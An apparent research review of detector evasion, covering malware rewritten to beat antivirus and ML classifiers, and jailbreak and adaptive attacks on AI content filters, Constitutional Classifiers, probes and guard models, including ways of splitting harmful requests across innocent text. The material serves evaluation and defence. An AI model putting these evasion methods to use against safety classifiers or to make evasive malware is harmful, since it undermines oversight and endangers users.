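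The researchers applied the tool to three worms (programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves), checked that the rewritten worms still worked, and ran four commercial scanners on them. Kaspersky and Ikarus missed all three, while McAfee and AntiVir missed one each. McAfee caught the other two by recognising data that the tool hadn't changed, and it missed them once the researchers altered that data too. The researchers also tested a research detector that identified worms by their behaviour, specifically copying themselves to another place on the disk. It caught all three original worms but none of the rewritten ones.

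The researchers tested only three worms, but they checked more thoroughly than most that their tool left programs working. The tool rewrote 774 Linux applications, of which 11 crashed. Of 13 Windows programs, 11 showed no problems, and one of the other two, the calculator, worked except when dividing by zero. Rewriting made the Linux programs' code more than three times as large on average, which Moser and colleagues thought would hardly deter a malware author.

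They considered flagging any program that shows signs of this rewriting, but legitimate companies also disguise their code to protect it from competitors, so this would cause false alarms. They recommended watching programs run, because most of these disguises stop mattering once the code executes. This is a good argument for behavioural detection, but they didn't test a behavioural detector, and an adversary facing one would use other kinds of evasion.

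### Feature space and problem space

A trained classifier works on a list of numbers, called features, that software computes from a program's file, such as the file's size or how many system functions the program uses. The feature space is the set of all possible lists, and the problem space is the set of actual programs.

An attacker can search for feature values that the classifier would pass, but he has evaded the detector only if a real program has those values and still does what he wants. For example, a classifier might tend to pass programs that use no network functions. The attacker can easily set the count of network functions to zero in the list of features, but malware that sends stolen files to a server needs those functions.

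*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) formalizes this distinction and proves necessary and sufficient conditions for a problem-space attack to exist. It also introduces side-effect features, which change as a by-product when an attacker edits a program to alter other features. In an invented example, a program scores 8 and the classifier flags anything above 5. In feature space, the attacker can lower the score to 4 by changing one feature. In the real program, that change requires extra code to keep the program working, and the extra code adds 2 points. The program scores 6, so the classifier still flags it.

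The paper describes two ways of searching. A gradient-driven search uses the classifier's gradient to choose which features to change, then looks for program edits that would produce those changes. A problem-driven search starts with edits to real programs and checks how the classifier responds. Problem-driven search suits a customer who can scan files but can't see how the classifier represents them. It also avoids much of the difficulty of turning feature changes into real programs, provided that the edits leave the program working.

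### Attacks on trained classifiers

*Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) automated this kind of search. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a reward when they succeed, and gradually learns which ones to choose. Here the actions were edits to Windows programs, and success meant getting past a classifier. The stated aim of this black-box attack was to produce evasive malware that still worked. The experimenters also tested whether training the classifier on such files would make it more robust.

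*MERLIN* (2022) developed the approach further, using two learning methods. The first evaded two research classifiers 100% and 98% of the time, and a stronger one, Ember, 67% of the time. The second evaded Ember 74.2% of the time. Against a well-known commercial antivirus product, the first method succeeded 30% of the time and the second 70%. The first result alone would have made the product look much more robust than it was. An evasion rate depends on the attack as well as the detector, so a low rate may just mean that nobody has tried a better attack yet.

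Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes an attack on CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around a neural network. The product ran its classifier on the customer's machine, so the researchers could examine the model and see the exact score of any file. Scores ran from −1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the most benign. The researchers found one change that worked on most malware and didn't require rewriting it. After the change, a hacking tool that had scored −852 scored 999, and the classifier rated 88.54% of a sample of 384 malicious files as benign.

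They also ran some of the altered files on machines protected by the product, and the files ran without being blocked. This is much better evidence than a clean scan, because it shows that those files still worked and that no other part of the product stopped them. They don't claim to have run all 384 files.

BlackBerry, which owned Cylance, disputed the description "universal bypass". In its first reply, BlackBerry (2019) said that the technique got past one component of the product in certain circumstances. The CERT Coordination Center's public notice about the flaw, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), reports that BlackBerry measured a success rate of 50% in its own tests. It adds that an attacker would need little effort at that rate. This seems right, since an attacker with a copy of the product would need two tries on average.

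To fix the flaw, BlackBerry added tamper checks to the software that extracts features, made the model less easily swayed when some features had disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It fixed the scoring on its own servers first and then updated the copies on customers' machines. According to the CERT Coordination Center, the automatic patch came out on 21 July, three days after Skylight Cyber published. On 7 September, Skylight Cyber reported that the attack still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the business edition.

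It is harder to say whether the fix was general. In September, BlackBerry (2019) announced that SE Labs, an independent testing company, had altered common malware using the original technique and others that attackers were likely to use, and that the updated product had caught every variation. BlackBerry had requested the test and didn't report the number of files in its announcement. Based on attacks on neural networks in other fields, the CERT Coordination Center expected the remaining features to leave an attacker enough freedom to evade detection, though it knew of no public evidence on whether this applied to files. The retest is reasonable evidence that BlackBerry fixed the published attack and similar ones. But Skylight Cyber had found the weakness by studying a particular model, and the retest can't show what someone would find by studying its replacement for as long.

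### The evasion competitions

In the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, many contestants received working Windows malware and tried to alter it so that trained classifiers would label it benign. The organisers ran each altered file in a sandbox to check that it still behaved like the original.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| People registered | About 70 | About 60 | More than 120 |
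| Result | 11 people evaded at least one classifier | 5 people evaded at least one classifier | The top contestants got 25 to 32 samples past all six |

In the 2019 evasion contest, contestants had full access to the three classifiers. The winner got all 50 samples past all three, scoring the maximum 150 points. MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*, a co-organiser's account, reports that one common kind of change broke some samples, and that signature scanning still caught most of the files altered in another common way. A product that combined signatures with a classifier would therefore have stopped many of the files that beat the classifier alone.

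The 2020 competition shows why it matters to check that the malware still runs. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) reports that, because of a programming mistake, the system accepted every file in the last five days, including files that crashed. When the organisers corrected this, the apparent winner lost first place. Without the correction, the competition would have rewarded someone for evading detection with programs that no longer worked as malware.

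The new winners had also entered their own classifier, and their results show why a detection rate on old attacks can mislead. In *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware*, Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2020) tested their classifier on 594 evasive files from the 2019 competition. It caught 88.91% of them, although those files had evaded all the 2019 classifiers. As attackers in 2020, they first reused their approach from the previous year, which got only 8 of the 50 new samples past their own classifier and 36 past the organisers'. After changing their approach, they got all 50 past all three classifiers. They knew how their own classifier worked, but they could only query the third, which another team had built.

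The winners' changes also helped the malware evade some products the winners hadn't targeted. CUJO AI submitted ten of the original samples to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files with many antivirus engines, and on average 79% of the engines flagged them. The average for the winners' versions was 62%. Rehearsing on one product may therefore help a malware author evade others, though in this case most engines still caught the files.

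The 2021 results look much better for the defenders. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that the best classifiers were wrong less than 0.2% of the time, over almost 90,000 submissions designed to evade them. No one achieved a perfect score. But 0.2% of 90,000 is 180 files, and an attacker may need only one. The winning team did far better than the overall rate, recording 196 evasions with 600 queries, counted across the six classifiers. CUJO AI thought the top teams had gained a slight edge from knowing their own classifiers.

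In a separate contest that year using phishing pages, four contestants evaded every anti-phishing classifier, and most needed only 5 to 8 queries on average for each success. CUJO AI had built the classifiers for the contest, so the result is weak evidence about commercial filters. It fits the problem-space argument, because a phishing page only has to look right to a person, while malware has to run.

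*Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, Elastic's announcement of the first contest, argued that trained classifiers are much less brittle than signatures because they generalise to previously unseen files. The experiments mostly support this. In 2004, random edits defeated many signatures, while the best classifiers of 2021 stopped nearly all of the files designed to evade them. The two tests used different malware and different rules, so the comparison is rough. A classifier that generalises well can still have a weakness that applies to most files, as Cylance's did.

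### Variants written by language models

Language models can now do some of the rewriting. *LLMalMorph* (2025) describes an experiment in which an open-source model rewrote the source code of ten Windows malware programs, one function at a time, under six kinds of instruction. The experimenters compiled 618 variants.

On VirusTotal, 449 of the variants (73%) had lower detection rates than the originals. The average relative reduction was 31% for one simple program and 10–15% for three more complex ones. If 60 engines flagged the original, a 15% reduction would leave 51. The variants did much better against a separate trained classifier, with a success rate of up to 91% for particular programs and instructions. For four of the programs, at least 66% of the evasive variants still did what the original did, so up to a third of the apparent successes may have been useless to an attacker.

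The method also relied on one of the experimenters, an expert in this kind of malware, to correct code that wouldn't compile and fill in parts that the model had left incomplete. According to the paper, an attacker would need to know C or C++ and understand the Windows programming interface. Newer models probably need less help, but the experiment can't show how much less.

The most important limitation is that the experimenters didn't feed the verdicts back to the model. It rewrote each function once, without any information about which earlier changes had worked, much like the random edits of 2004. A customer with his own copy of a detector could keep the variants that evaded it best and alter those again.

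### Old and new samples in the same test

Some of the high detection rates that classifiers achieve in published research come from the way researchers choose their samples. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, examined this for Android malware, where published F1 scores reached 0.99. The F1 score combines the detection rate, d, with the share of alarms that are real, p:

F1 = 2 × p × d / (p + d)

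A perfect detector scores 1. Pendlebury and colleagues argued that two kinds of bias commonly inflate these scores, and they built a testing framework to remove both. They used it to test three published classifiers on 129,000 apps spanning three years.

Temporal bias arises when researchers ignore the dates of their samples. If they collect apps from 2014 to 2016 and split them randomly into training and test sets, the classifier may learn from a 2016 version of a malware family and then face the 2014 version in the test. A real detector can't train on malware that nobody has written yet. In a fair test, the classifier trains only on older apps and is tested on newer ones. The malicious and innocent apps should also come from the same period, or the classifier can score well by learning to tell old apps from new ones.

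Spatial bias comes from using an unrealistic ratio of malware to harmless samples. As in the earlier base-rate example, a smaller share of alarms is real when malware is rarer, which lowers the F1 score. The same classifier, with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, scores 0.94 if malware makes up half of the test set, 0.90 if it makes up 10%, and about 0.62 if it makes up 1%.

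How well a detector works also depends on where the samples come from. Ceschin and colleagues' classifier worked well on malware from Brazil but surprisingly badly on samples from the 2019 competition. A version trained on a more international collection did well on the competition samples but badly on the Brazilian ones.

A malware author's latest program is newer than anything the victim's classifier trained on, so a test resembles his situation only if the classifier trains on older programs and is tested on newer ones. Even that test probably overstates how well the detector would do against him, because it uses malware that has changed over time for many reasons, while he has edited his program specifically to evade this detector. Retraining helps keep a classifier current, but *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the work, found that even retrained classifiers may not perform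 consistently over time.

### What happens outside the laboratory

Researchers usually keep the detector fixed during tests so that they can compare attacks. *Mutate to Bypass* (2026), which tested a language-model system against commercial EDR products, left the products at their default settings and returned the machines to a clean state after each test. A malware author can rehearse the same way, so the setup is a realistic test of what he can find out. It is less informative about the victim's copy of the product, which may have stricter settings and newer updates.

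Disconnecting a product from its vendor's servers has a similar effect. *Whetstones* (2026) ran Microsoft Defender for Linux with cloud submission turned off, the same condition a malware author works under when testing offline. But a victim's connected copy may send the file to the vendor for further analysis, so a program that gets past the disconnected copy may be detected by the connected one.

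Most experiments also cover only a small part of what customers use. *Evaluating Endpoint Detection Robustness Against Genetic Algorithm Driven Code Transformations* (2026) used a limited set of antivirus engines and one kind of malicious program, and cautions that results may differ between vendors, company configurations and signature versions. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) treats the detector more broadly, as a system of several components with trade-offs between accuracy, efficiency and robustness. An evasion rate for one component can be much higher than the rate for the whole product, although Skylight Cyber's tests show that the other components don't always help.

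An experiment that ends when a file gets through also can't show how long the evasion would have lasted. Cylance's case is unusual because there is a public record of what happened next, but there the researchers published their attack, which gave the vendor the details immediately. A criminal wouldn't publish his, so the vendor would have to obtain a copy of his file or notice its behaviour on a customer's machine. If he used it against only a few victims, that could take much longer than three days.

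## Experiments on content filters and AI output classifiers

The malware researchers mostly had the detector on their own machines. In hosted screening, the detector stays on the provider's servers, and some of the early experiments under these conditions were on filters for abusive comments.

### Filters for abusive text

Perspective, a Google service, gives each comment a toxicity score that websites can use to decide what to publish. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini and colleagues (2017) took toxic phrases from Perspective's website and made small changes that left the meaning obvious to a human reader. The scores consistently fell to the level of non-toxic phrases. The researchers could not see inside the model, but they could submit text and see its score. They tested too few phrases to show how common the weakness was.

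Gröndahl and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, rebuilt seven published hate-speech detectors and found that each worked well only on the kind of data it was trained on. Automatic changes to spelling and spacing, or the addition of harmless words, also easily misled all seven, and a combination of these changes misled Perspective too. Training the detectors on altered text reduced the problem but didn't solve it. Character-based detectors were harder to mislead than word-based ones.

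A misspelled insult still offends its reader, so abusers lose almost nothing by altering the spelling. AI providers now use language models as classifiers, which handle odd spelling much better because their training text contains a lot of it. An adversary therefore has to hide the meaning of a request from the classifier while keeping it understandable to the AI model behind it.

### How a provider builds a classifier around a language model

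*Constitutional Classifiers* describes Anthropic's method, which starts with a written policy, called a constitution, that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. The policy on chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. Listing permitted topics is meant to keep the classifier from blocking everything that mentions chemicals.

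Anthropic then used the policy to generate training examples. A language model that the company hadn't trained to refuse wrote questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software created more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also generated new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Contractors supplied ordinary harmless text, so Anthropic didn't need its customers' conversations for this. When the policy changes, the company can generate new examples and retrain.

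In the 2025 design, one classifier checks the customer's question and another checks the answer. Anthropic tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit was an increase of half a percentage point in refusals on a public collection of longer chatbot conversations.

Customers expect to see an answer while the model is still writing it, so the output classifier can't wait for the end. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the system stops the answer. For example, if the threshold is 0.6 and the estimates for the first three tokens would be 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the system stops the answer at the second token, even though the third estimate would have been below the threshold.

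Anthropic trained the classifier with this in mind. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the estimates at each token, the training compares the correct label with

pₜ = (1 − w) × sₜ + w × (the highest of s₁ to sₜ)

The weight w rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. At the start, each estimate counts separately, which keeps training stable. By the end, only the highest estimate so far counts, as it does when the classifier is deployed. The classifier therefore learns to avoid briefly high estimates in the middle of a harmless answer.

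### What the developer's own tests found

Anthropic organised the tests in this part and the next. It first invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws. About 183 took an active part. They were asked to find a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one.

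Software graded each answer by comparing it with answers from an unrestricted model. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as many points as the average unrestricted answer. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as an unrestricted model would give, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports. Anthropic thought even these scores were too high, because the best reports tended to earn points with long, padded answers or vague rewordings of the question. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a bug that had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier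 flagged a response.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. No provider could sell a service like that, so the experiment shows only that a very strict classifier can withstand a lot of effort to evade it.

Anthropic then built a version that was more practical for customers, with a policy that covered only chemical weapons. The company first tested it with 10,000 machine-generated attacks, of which 86% succeeded on the unguarded model and 4.4% on the guarded one. The 0.38-point rise in refusals reported earlier was not statistically significant, though it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. When Anthropic applied the improved method to the prototype's broader policy, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

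From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded model with eight questions about chemical weapons. By Anthropic's count, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had something close to one. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

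The 3,700 hours equal a little under two years of work for one person, at 2,000 hours a year. Few ordinary customers would spend that long, but a well-funded group could. Anthropic gave two reasons why the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real adversary would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and closed the gaps.

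Both reasons seem fair, although an expert would need the grader less because he could judge many of the answers himself. The second reason is probably more important. A provider that acted on its records would have had five days of failures to learn from before anyone got through.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the first test counted only universal jailbreaks. He thought a method that worked on some of the questions would already show a worrying gap. Anthropic chose this standard because a beginner needs reliable help with nearly every step of a difficult process. Its paper gives a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. In a ten-step process, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

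This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that he gets one attempt at each and has no other source of information. Under the same assumptions, a specialist who is missing a single step has a 60% chance. So Willison's criticism applies mainly to people who already know most of what they need.

### The successor and its record

Cunningham and colleagues began their 2026 work by attacking the 2025 design again and found two general weaknesses. An adversary could scatter a harmful request through innocent material so that the input classifier missed it, or get the model to word its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. Both attacks worked because the system judged questions and answers separately, which is why its successor judges them together.

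Disguises of this kind also make the model less useful to the adversary. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% correctly. Its score fell to 32% under one disguise and 49% under another. An attack on an AI system, like edited malware, has to get past detection and still work. The gap between the two scores worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces performance less.

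Human attackers tested four designs by trying to get answers to eight target questions. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it drew answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on live traffic | Added computing (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
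| Question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages, using internal calculations | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last row covers the production system. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on it, and none found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions at half the normal detail. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

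But the counts are small. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If attempts were independent, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%, so the improvement is likely but not certain. At the rate of the design in the second row, one or none would turn up nearly half the time, so the same calculation can't distinguish the production system from that design. The comparison is also rough because the designs guarded different models, and the questions and prizes changed between tests.

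The bounty participants found no attack on the two-stage design that got every question answered. But experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Anthropic announced that the production system's refusal rate was 87% lower than the original's, 0.05% compared with 0.38%. But the older figure came from a sample of conversations and a policy on chemical weapons alone. When Cunningham and colleagues measured all four designs on live traffic, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% with the first design to 0.050% with the last. The two designs in between refused even less. The saving in computing is much larger, and it is easier to accept because nobody was trying to defeat that measurement. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

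Cunningham and colleagues published the work at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Peer review provides some check on the methods, but reviewers don't normally repeat experiments such as the 1,700 hours of attacks reported here.

### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

The 4.4% success rate came from 10,000 attack prompts that Anthropic had generated in advance and did not change in response to refusals. People in the public demonstration could learn from each refusal, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

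The same thing had happened earlier with image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) examined nine then-recent defences against images altered to fool a classifier. Seven of them worked mainly by disrupting the calculation that standard attacks used to find a good alteration. New attacks that got around this disruption defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

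In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini and colleagues (2019) drew on such lessons to advise anyone proposing a defence to state what the attacker knows and can do, and then to attack the defence in earnest with that knowledge. Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still defeated all thirteen published defences they examined, although many of the developers had tried to run adaptive tests of their own. The developers' attacks had often been too weak or had missed the part of the defence that mattered.

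Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences for language models against adaptive attacks. For most of the defences, more than 90% of these attacks succeeded, compared with originally reported success rates near zero. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured how much a detector's score depends on the test. They put several safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, and tested them using 100 forbidden requests. One was a likelihood filter, which blocks text that a language model finds improbable, such as strings of nonsense. Two were probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal calculations. Another was a guard model, a separate language model that judges both prompts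 and answers. The table gives the share of prompts each blocked.

| Safeguard | Plain forbidden requests | One fixed attack added to every request | Prompts optimised against that safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Probe, middle layer | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Probe, early layer | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% |

The likelihood filter would have seemed perfect to someone who tested it only with the fixed attack. The guard model looks strong in every column, and when Alotaibi and Ahmed graded the answers, they found that only 3% of the optimised attacks on it had succeeded. A different adaptive attack they then tried, in which a language model kept rewriting its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time with about a thirtieth as many attempts.

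The middle-layer probe is relevant to Anthropic's production system, which also relies on a probe. Anthropic argues that probes are hard to fool because an attacker can change what a model writes more easily than how it represents a request internally. In this experiment, the probe was good at telling harmful plain requests from harmless ones, but it blocked none of the 300 optimised prompts.

The two findings are compatible. Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacker could check candidate prompts against the probe without limit, while Anthropic's customers see only whether an answer stops. Anthropic's probe also uses every layer of a much larger model and is paired with a second classifier. Still, a probe's strength probably depends a good deal on the provider keeping its scores private.

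### Whether layers fail together

Providers stack detectors in the hope that one will catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same things. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of attacks that get past two detectors separately, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the standard formula for the share that gets past both:

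share past both = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to 5.5%. At a correlation of 1 it is 10%, and the second detector adds nothing. Multiplying the two miss rates may therefore greatly overstate how much a second detector helps.

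The formula applies only when both detectors see the same prompts. An adaptive attacker writes different prompts for different detectors, so Alotaibi and Ahmed took several measurements, using seven safeguards in all.

The researchers first attacked each safeguard separately and compared which of the 100 forbidden requests got through. For pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Some requests were easier to get answered than others even without a safeguard, and two independent runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62. Allowing for this removed 71% of the correlation between safeguards, and what was left was too small to show that any two shared a weakness.

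They also ran 800 of the attackers' final prompts through every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts. Two other safeguards blocked very few, so a company that had bought all four would have had almost no protection against these attacks.

The researchers also attacked the assembled system, since that is what a provider cares about. The prediction in the table is the share of requests that got past every safeguard when they attacked each one separately.

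| System | Prediction | Measured | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |

Six weak safeguards together worked better than the best of them alone, but the gain was less than half of what was predicted. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member. With all seven safeguards in place, the guard model provided nearly all of the protection, and the remaining differences were too small to be meaningful.

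Stacking the seven safeguards also increased needless refusals. Vicuna alone refused 8 of 100 harmless requests, and adding a single safeguard raised this to at most 39. In separate tests, 60 of the requests were refused with at least one of the safeguards. The combined system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Some safeguards change the prompt or the way the model answers, so the others had to handle prompts or answers they hadn't faced in separate tests. On a second set of harmless requests, the system refused 398 of 400.

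The experiments used small, old models and single-message attacks, and software graded the answers. One of the two researchers labelled 618 answers by hand, mostly ones that were hard for the software to grade, and counted 494 as successful attacks, while the software had counted 402. The absolute success rates may therefore be too low, although using the hand labels didn't change the conclusion about correlations.

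Cunningham and colleagues had more success combining detectors. They tested their probe and a separate classifier on a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The two made less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers did, and together they let fewer attacks through than either alone. The weights were tuned on the same exchanges, so the result looks somewhat better than it would on new attacks. Their system averages the two scores, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed let any safeguard refuse on its own. With averaging, a low score from one detector can offset a false alarm from the other, which is probably one reason adding a layer needn't add many refusals.

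No one yet knows how much the failures of strong commercial safeguards overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that their method stops working when a safeguard blocks almost everything, because there are too few failures to compare. On Llama 2, which refuses far more readily than Vicuna, none of 300 attacks got past all seven safeguards, but the system also refused every harmless request in the test.

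### What an attacker has to pay for

A claim that a detector withstood a given number of attempts means little unless we know what the attacker could do between attempts. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to record this. The paper studies distillation, in which a customer trains their own model on another model's answers. Some providers try to prevent this by altering the answers so that they are still useful to read but are poor training data.

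Their framework describes an attacker with three items:

- The query budget is the number of times he can call the provider's model.
- The data budget is the number of different prompts he has.
- The interface profile lists what he can send and what he gets back, such as whether he can write the beginning of the model's answer or see the probabilities of its words.

Libon and colleagues put no limit on the work an attacker does on his own computers. They reason that a provider controls access to its service, while local computing depends only on the attacker's resources. He can sort, clean and compare the service's answers for as long as he likes without the provider noticing.

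In a case study, Libon and colleagues retested antidistillation sampling, a defence against model copying. Its developers had tested it with an attacker who asked each question once and trained on whatever came back. Libon and colleagues kept the same 5,231 maths questions and the same number of queries, but let the attacker do a simple clean-up of the answers before training. The copied model's accuracy rose significantly above the level in the original test. The defence had looked stronger than it was because the attacker in that test used the answers as they were.

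The public demonstration of Constitutional Classifiers had eight target questions and a query budget of 300,000 chats, or roughly 900 per participant. The interface included a grader, which real customers don't have. Participants could also do anything they wanted on their own machines, and in the earlier bounty some used other language models to help develop their attacks. Reporting only hours and attempts leaves out this work.

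The assumption that an attacker can work locally for free is a good one for distillation, because he can train his copy and measure how well it performs. It is weaker for weapons. Although an adversary can generate and sort prompts locally for free, if he lacks the expertise to judge an answer, he has to test it in a laboratory, which costs money and may attract attention.

Providers can change the other items. Starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic stopped letting customers write the beginning of the model's answer, and many providers have restricted access to word probabilities. Honest developers lose these features too. Query limits fail if the attacker can get around them, and Libon and colleagues cite OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, sent its queries through third parties to avoid detection.

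### Attacks that cause false alarms

An adversary can also harm a service by making its detector block innocent people. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied guard models that screen pictures together with text. In their scenario, an attacker makes tiny changes to ordinary photographs and posts them online. Other people download the photographs and use them in legitimate requests, which the guard model rejects. The attacker might be a competitor who wants the service to look unreliable.

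The attacker can't know what the victims will write, so the altered picture has to trigger a false alarm alongside almost any text. Shi and colleagues tested this on four open-weight guard models, using everyday pictures and realistic requests that the attacker hadn't seen. The guard models wrongly flagged almost none of the original pictures, but they flagged between 75.6% and 85.9% after the stronger of two levels of alteration. Common processing such as compression or blurring weakened the attack, but it still worked more than 60% of the time.

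The attacker could also target a particular category, such as violent or sexual content, and the guard models then assigned that category to between 77% and 81% of the altered pictures. This matters for any provider that counts blocked requests to decide whether to close an account, because a customer could collect several serious violations by editing holiday photographs found online.

In all of these tests the attacker had the guard model's parameters. When Shi and colleagues tried pictures made for one guard model on the other three, between 0.7% and 3.7% succeeded. They attribute this to differences in how the models process images. Practising on a freely available guard model would therefore have helped little against a different one, at least with this method. However, they hadn't tried to make the attack transfer, and they regarded the lack of transfer as an advantage, since a competitor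 using the attack wouldn't want to disrupt its own service. The risk is greatest for a provider that runs a public guard model unchanged, because attackers can download the same model.

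## Detectors the customer can inspect, reconfigure or remove

An attacker who practises on a downloaded guard model still has to get past the copy that a provider runs. With local screening, the only copy monitoring him runs on his own system, so he may be able to turn it off instead of evading it. Some hosted AI services also let customers adjust some filters, while the provider controls the rest.

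### Adjustable filters on cloud services

Google puts two layers of filters around its Gemini models. One layer applies to every prompt and answer, and customers can't modify or disable it. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes it as protection against severe harms, such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. On Google's Vertex AI platform, these fixed filters also block personally identifiable information, according to Google Cloud.

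Customers control the other layer. Google Cloud lets them set a blocking threshold for categories such as hate speech, harassment, and sexually explicit or dangerous content. They can block everything rated low or above, medium or above, only high, or nothing, or turn the filter off. They can also choose whether the filter considers only probability or severity as well. This choice matters for text that is almost certainly a mild insult or has a small chance of being a serious threat.

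According to Google's *Safety settings*, all the adjustable filters, including one for jailbreak attempts, are off by default. Another version of Google's documentation gives a stricter default, blocking anything with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe. If a tester reports only that he used "the default settings", readers may not know which settings he tested.

Microsoft has kept more control. According to its *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, every customer in 2024 could set thresholds for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, but needed Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off. Only "managed customers", who work with a Microsoft account team, could apply for full control. *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* set similar conditions for changes to abuse monitoring, a separate process that checks customers' traffic for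 misuse. These rules may have changed, although a 2026 answer on Microsoft Learn, the company's help site, still tells customers to apply if they want more relaxed filtering. Microsoft acknowledges that it may detect abuse less accurately when a customer has modified monitoring and nobody reviews the traffic.

Suppose a filter rates 50 of 100 harmful answers as high, 30 as medium and 20 as low. It catches 80 of them at the medium threshold, 50 at the high threshold, and none when it is off. If medium is the default, a tester will report a detection rate of 80%, which doesn't apply to a customer who has turned the filter off. If the filter is off by default, the tester measures only the model and the fixed filters, which is already the worst case because a customer can only make the settings stricter.

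A business that builds a chatbot on one of these services can use the adjustable filters to screen its own users, who cannot access the settings. The filters do nothing against a business that is itself the adversary. To learn how well the service would stop that business, a tester should use the weakest settings a customer can choose without approval. Requiring approval for weaker settings adds an obstacle only if the provider checks applicants properly. The ransomware group Nitrogen obtained security software by impersonating real companies, and someone could try the same with an AI provider.

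### Guard models and open weights

Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are open-weight guard models. Whoever runs gpt-oss-safeguard also writes the policy it applies. A company can put either model on its own servers and screen its customers' requests, much as Anthropic does with its own output classifiers. But someone who runs an open-weight chatbot at home can leave out the guard model, and the chatbot will still work.

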